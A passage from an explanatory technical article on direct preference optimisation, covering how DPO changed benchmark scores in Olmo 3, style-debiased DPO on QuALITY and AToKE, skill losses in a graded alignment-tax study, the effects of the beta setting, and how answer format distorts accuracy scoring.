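| MMLU | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PopQA | +3.9 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +4.8 |
| IFEval | −2.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Safety | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −3.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +6.7 | +9.5 | +21.5 | +27.5 |

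Most scores rose, but both Think models became worse at following precise instructions, and the larger Instruct model lost 3.2 points on safety. Think 7B's drop on MATH is much larger than the usual variation between runs on that test, about 0.25 points.

Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO with continued SFT on a development version of Think 7B. SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered the model's average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs containing those responses raised it to 72.9. They suggest that the model had already trained on better examples, so it had little left to gain from imitation.

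The type of prompt in the preference data did not reliably predict which skills would improve. Adding more programming prompts to the Instruct preference data lowered scores on programming tests. Adding more preference pairs did not always help either, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset.

The larger Qwen model that wrote the preferred responses tended to write more than the smaller one, so training on the pairs also made Olmo 3's answers longer. The developers had found that extra length helped with reasoning, so for Instruct they limited the length difference to 100 tokens only in the chat and multi-turn pairs. Instruct has to do its working in the answer, so some of its gain of 12 to 15 points on MATH may come from writing out more steps, which is a change in style that also makes the answers more correct.

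Scores on PopQA, the most direct test of factual recall in the table, rose by about four to five points in all four models. The preference pairs probably didn't contain many of the facts it tests. Ettinger and colleagues list its metric as exact-match recall, which presumably counts the right answer anywhere in a response, so a longer response has more chances to include it. The later RLVR stage lowered Instruct 7B from 20.7% to 14.1%, below its score before DPO. Such quick changes in both directions suggest that the score depends on how a model answers as well as on the facts it has learned.

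### When most rejected responses are correct

*Style-Debiased DPO* examines preference data in which most of the rejected responses are factually correct.

The study first continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question. This raised the model's score from 41.2% to 56.2% when it answered without access to the articles. The researchers then built 52,582 preference pairs from new questions about the same articles. The preferred response was a reference answer based on the source, and the rejected one was the model's own answer. A judge model with access to the articles rated about two thirds of the rejected answers factually correct. In those pairs, DPO would lower the probability of a correct answer mainly because its length and wording differed from the reference.

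The method keeps the usual loss for pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, and reverses the preference in the other pairs. With $p$ for the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is wrong, the losses are

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)\quad\text{and}\quad-\frac{p}{1-p}\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The paper illustrates this with five pairs. Each pair pushes the model one unit towards the reference style, and two of them also push it one unit towards correct facts. Ordinary DPO therefore gives a total of five units of style and two of fact. The new method reverses the three pairs that differ only in style and gives each a weight of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The style total is then $2-3\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0$, while the two units of fact remain.

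This cancellation is exact only for the average gradient at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. Assuming the same style difference is a reasonable approximation here, because all the reference answers follow one template and a single model wrote all the rejected ones. Discarding the pairs with correct rejected answers would leave the style difference in the remaining pairs. With ordinary DPO, this filtering gave a best score of 56.8%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

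Ordinary DPO on all the pairs reached at most 56.5%, while the style-debiased version reached 59.2%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes both methods look better than they are. Over three runs, the style-debiased models averaged 58.6% at their best checkpoints but only 56.8% at the end of training, barely above the starting point.

The results on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, are much clearer. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal until 1976, and the model has to give the right club for the period in the question. The table shows overall accuracy for three models after continued pretraining on such facts, and then after each kind of DPO.

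| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage to the two models whose rejected answers were mostly correct, and almost none to the third. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern fits the explanation well.

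### Better retrieval or new knowledge?

The researchers interpret the gains as better retrieval of knowledge the model already had. The model had evidently learned many of the facts during continued pretraining, since most of its own answers were correct. Both kinds of DPO used the same reference answers, so if those answers had raised accuracy by teaching new facts, ordinary DPO should have benefited too. The main difference was whether training made the model's own correct answers less likely.

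That argument is plausible but incomplete. Ordinary DPO could have taught the model some facts while making others harder to recall, leaving no net gain. On AToKE, about 57,000 of Llama's training pairs gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, and these pairs covered the same facts as the test, so the model could have learned some facts from them. A stronger test would leave some facts out of the DPO pairs and check whether the model also became better at recalling those.

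QuALITY provides better evidence for retrieval, because the test questions differed from the training questions. Before DPO, the model's answers averaged 28 words and usually gave only the chosen letter, although the prompt asked for reasoning. Ordinary DPO shortened them to 15 words. At its best checkpoint, the style-debiased model wrote 200 words, recalling parts of the story before choosing. On the 443 questions that only this model answered reliably, the recalled passage typically contained the answer.

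A method meant to remove the effect of style therefore changed the model's style considerably, and the change may have helped it recall stored facts. On another 303 questions, though, both the starting model and ordinary DPO did reliably better than the style-debiased model. When the style-debiased model was wrong, it usually wrote a coherent but false version of the story, just as confidently as when it was right. To test how much of the gain requires DPO, researchers could make the starting model write a similar recollection before answering, for instance by supplying the recollection's opening words.

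### Losing one skill and keeping another

An average over many tests can hide a large drop in performance on one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times with different random seeds and tested it on three tasks involving company filings. The training loss combined a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens with an SFT term on the preferred responses.

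When the model had to extract three fields from a passage, its accuracy went from 97.5% to 97.0%, which counts as equivalent under Yuan's test. When it had to choose a software tool and fill in the tool's arguments, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. Accuracy fell most, from 93.8% to 63.6%, when the model had to sort a question into one of five categories by writing a label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

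The next table shows how results on the labelling task change during training. The margins are per token and include the factor $\beta$, so they aren't comparable with the sums over whole responses used earlier. The KL divergence from the reference model is a per-token average over the correct *extraction* answers.

| Scaled margin | KL on extraction | Labels correct | Invalid label | Valid but wrong label |
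|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.022 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.1 | 0.057 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.1 | 0.083 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.7 | 0.082 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

The KL divergence rose and then levelled off, but Yuan measured it only on the task where performance held up, so it can't explain the damage to labelling. A low KL on one kind of text is weak evidence of how much the model has changed on another.

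In the middle of training, the model often invented labels that looked right but weren't on the list, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Invented labels later became less common, but wrong choices among the valid labels kept increasing. Before DPO, all errors together came to 6.2%, so wrong choices account for at least 19 of the 30 points lost. DPO therefore damaged the answers themselves more than their format.

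Yuan suggests that labelling suffered most because its one-word answers were least like the long analytical answers that most of the pairs preferred. Ordinary forgetting could also explain the result, since SFT had taught the labels with 130 examples and the preference data contained no labelling examples. But the preference data contained no extraction examples either, and the model kept that skill. With only three tasks, it is hard to separate these explanations. A run with the SFT term alone would show whether the DPO part of the loss caused the decline.

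### Does the route to a given $\beta$ matter?

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports that small changes in $\beta$ can alter a model's abilities and that earlier training can leave lasting damage. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.1. The probes compare the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers to fixed questions, and a positive score means the right answer has the higher average.

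In the main set of Mistral runs, the logic score was positive only at $\beta=0.008$, 0.010 and 0.012. It was slightly negative at 0.009, and repeated runs near these values sometimes gave scores with opposite signs. Arithmetic scores stayed between 2.3 and 2.8 throughout. The logic score averages only three questions, so a change in its sign is weak evidence of a sudden change in reasoning. At $\beta=0.01$, for example, the average was +0.04, but the scores for the individual questions were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62.

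To test whether training at a higher $\beta$ first affects the result, Pollanen trained one set of Mistral models for 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$, and another for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second. Pollanen concludes that training at the higher $\beta$ caused damage that lowering it did not undo. But the second set also trained for twice as long, which can cause harm by itself, and the experiment had no control trained for 400 steps at 0.01.

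In the DPO loss, a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference, but Pollanen treats it as stronger pressure to change. The reported preference margin for Mistral rose from 1.4 at the lowest $\beta$ to 8.3 at the highest. If that margin includes the factor $\beta$, as is common, the margin without it fell from about 2,800 to 83, and the models with the highest $\beta$ had moved least from the reference.

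Across the study's 13 Llama-2 models, a larger reported margin went with a lower logic score (a correlation of −0.91). There were too few probes to show that reasoning in general became worse, but developers choosing a checkpoint can't assume that the one with the largest margin is the most capable.

### When format affects the score

Yuan's extraction task shows how scoring rules can create a false loss of accuracy. Partway through training, the models often began writing "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". Average accuracy was 61.6% with exact matching but 98.8% when either form counted as correct. Exact matching would also make a model seem to have learned something if it had only adopted the expected format.

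Tests that avoid free writing have the same weakness. In the AToKE experiments, the researchers tested models on MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without the chat format the models had learned. The original Gemma model scored 29.0%, close to guessing. After continued pretraining on facts about people and their careers, it scored 52.8%. The researchers concluded that the test format caused the low starting score, and left it out of their comparison.

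The QuALITY results also depend on the scoring rule. The researchers scored only answers that followed the required format, and separately reported how often each model's answers did. Multiplying the score by that rate gives a rough estimate of what the score would be if answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. The table includes SamPO, which corrects only for length.

| Training | Correct among valid answers | Valid answers | Correct among all answers |
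|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.2% | 95.4% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary DPO, end of training | 54.6% | 97.1% | 53.1% |
| SamPO, end of training | 57.3% | 99.6% | 57.1% |
| Style-debiased DPO, best checkpoint | 59.2% | 93.1% | 55.1% |

On this stricter count, the style-debiased model's gain falls by half, and SamPO, which answers in two words, comes out ahead. Scoring only valid answers comes closer to measuring what a model knows, while scoring all answers measures how often the model is useful to someone who needs the required format.

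Reporting both counts is therefore the simplest way to separate format from correctness. Another way is to give the earlier checkpoint a few examples in the later one's format and see how much of the gap remains. Length needs a separate control. Geng and colleagues used reversed pairs, which show that a gain depends on the direction of the preference but don't separate format from correctness, because reversing a pair reverses both.

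Ettinger and colleagues gave the SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 Think 7B up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and the DPO version still solved more. A model that can solve a problem but often presents the answer badly should get at least one of many attempts right, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the gain. DPO probably enabled the model to find some solutions that the SFT version rarely found. The paper doesn't report the same comparison for Instruct, where the gains were larger and a change in writing style could explain more of them.
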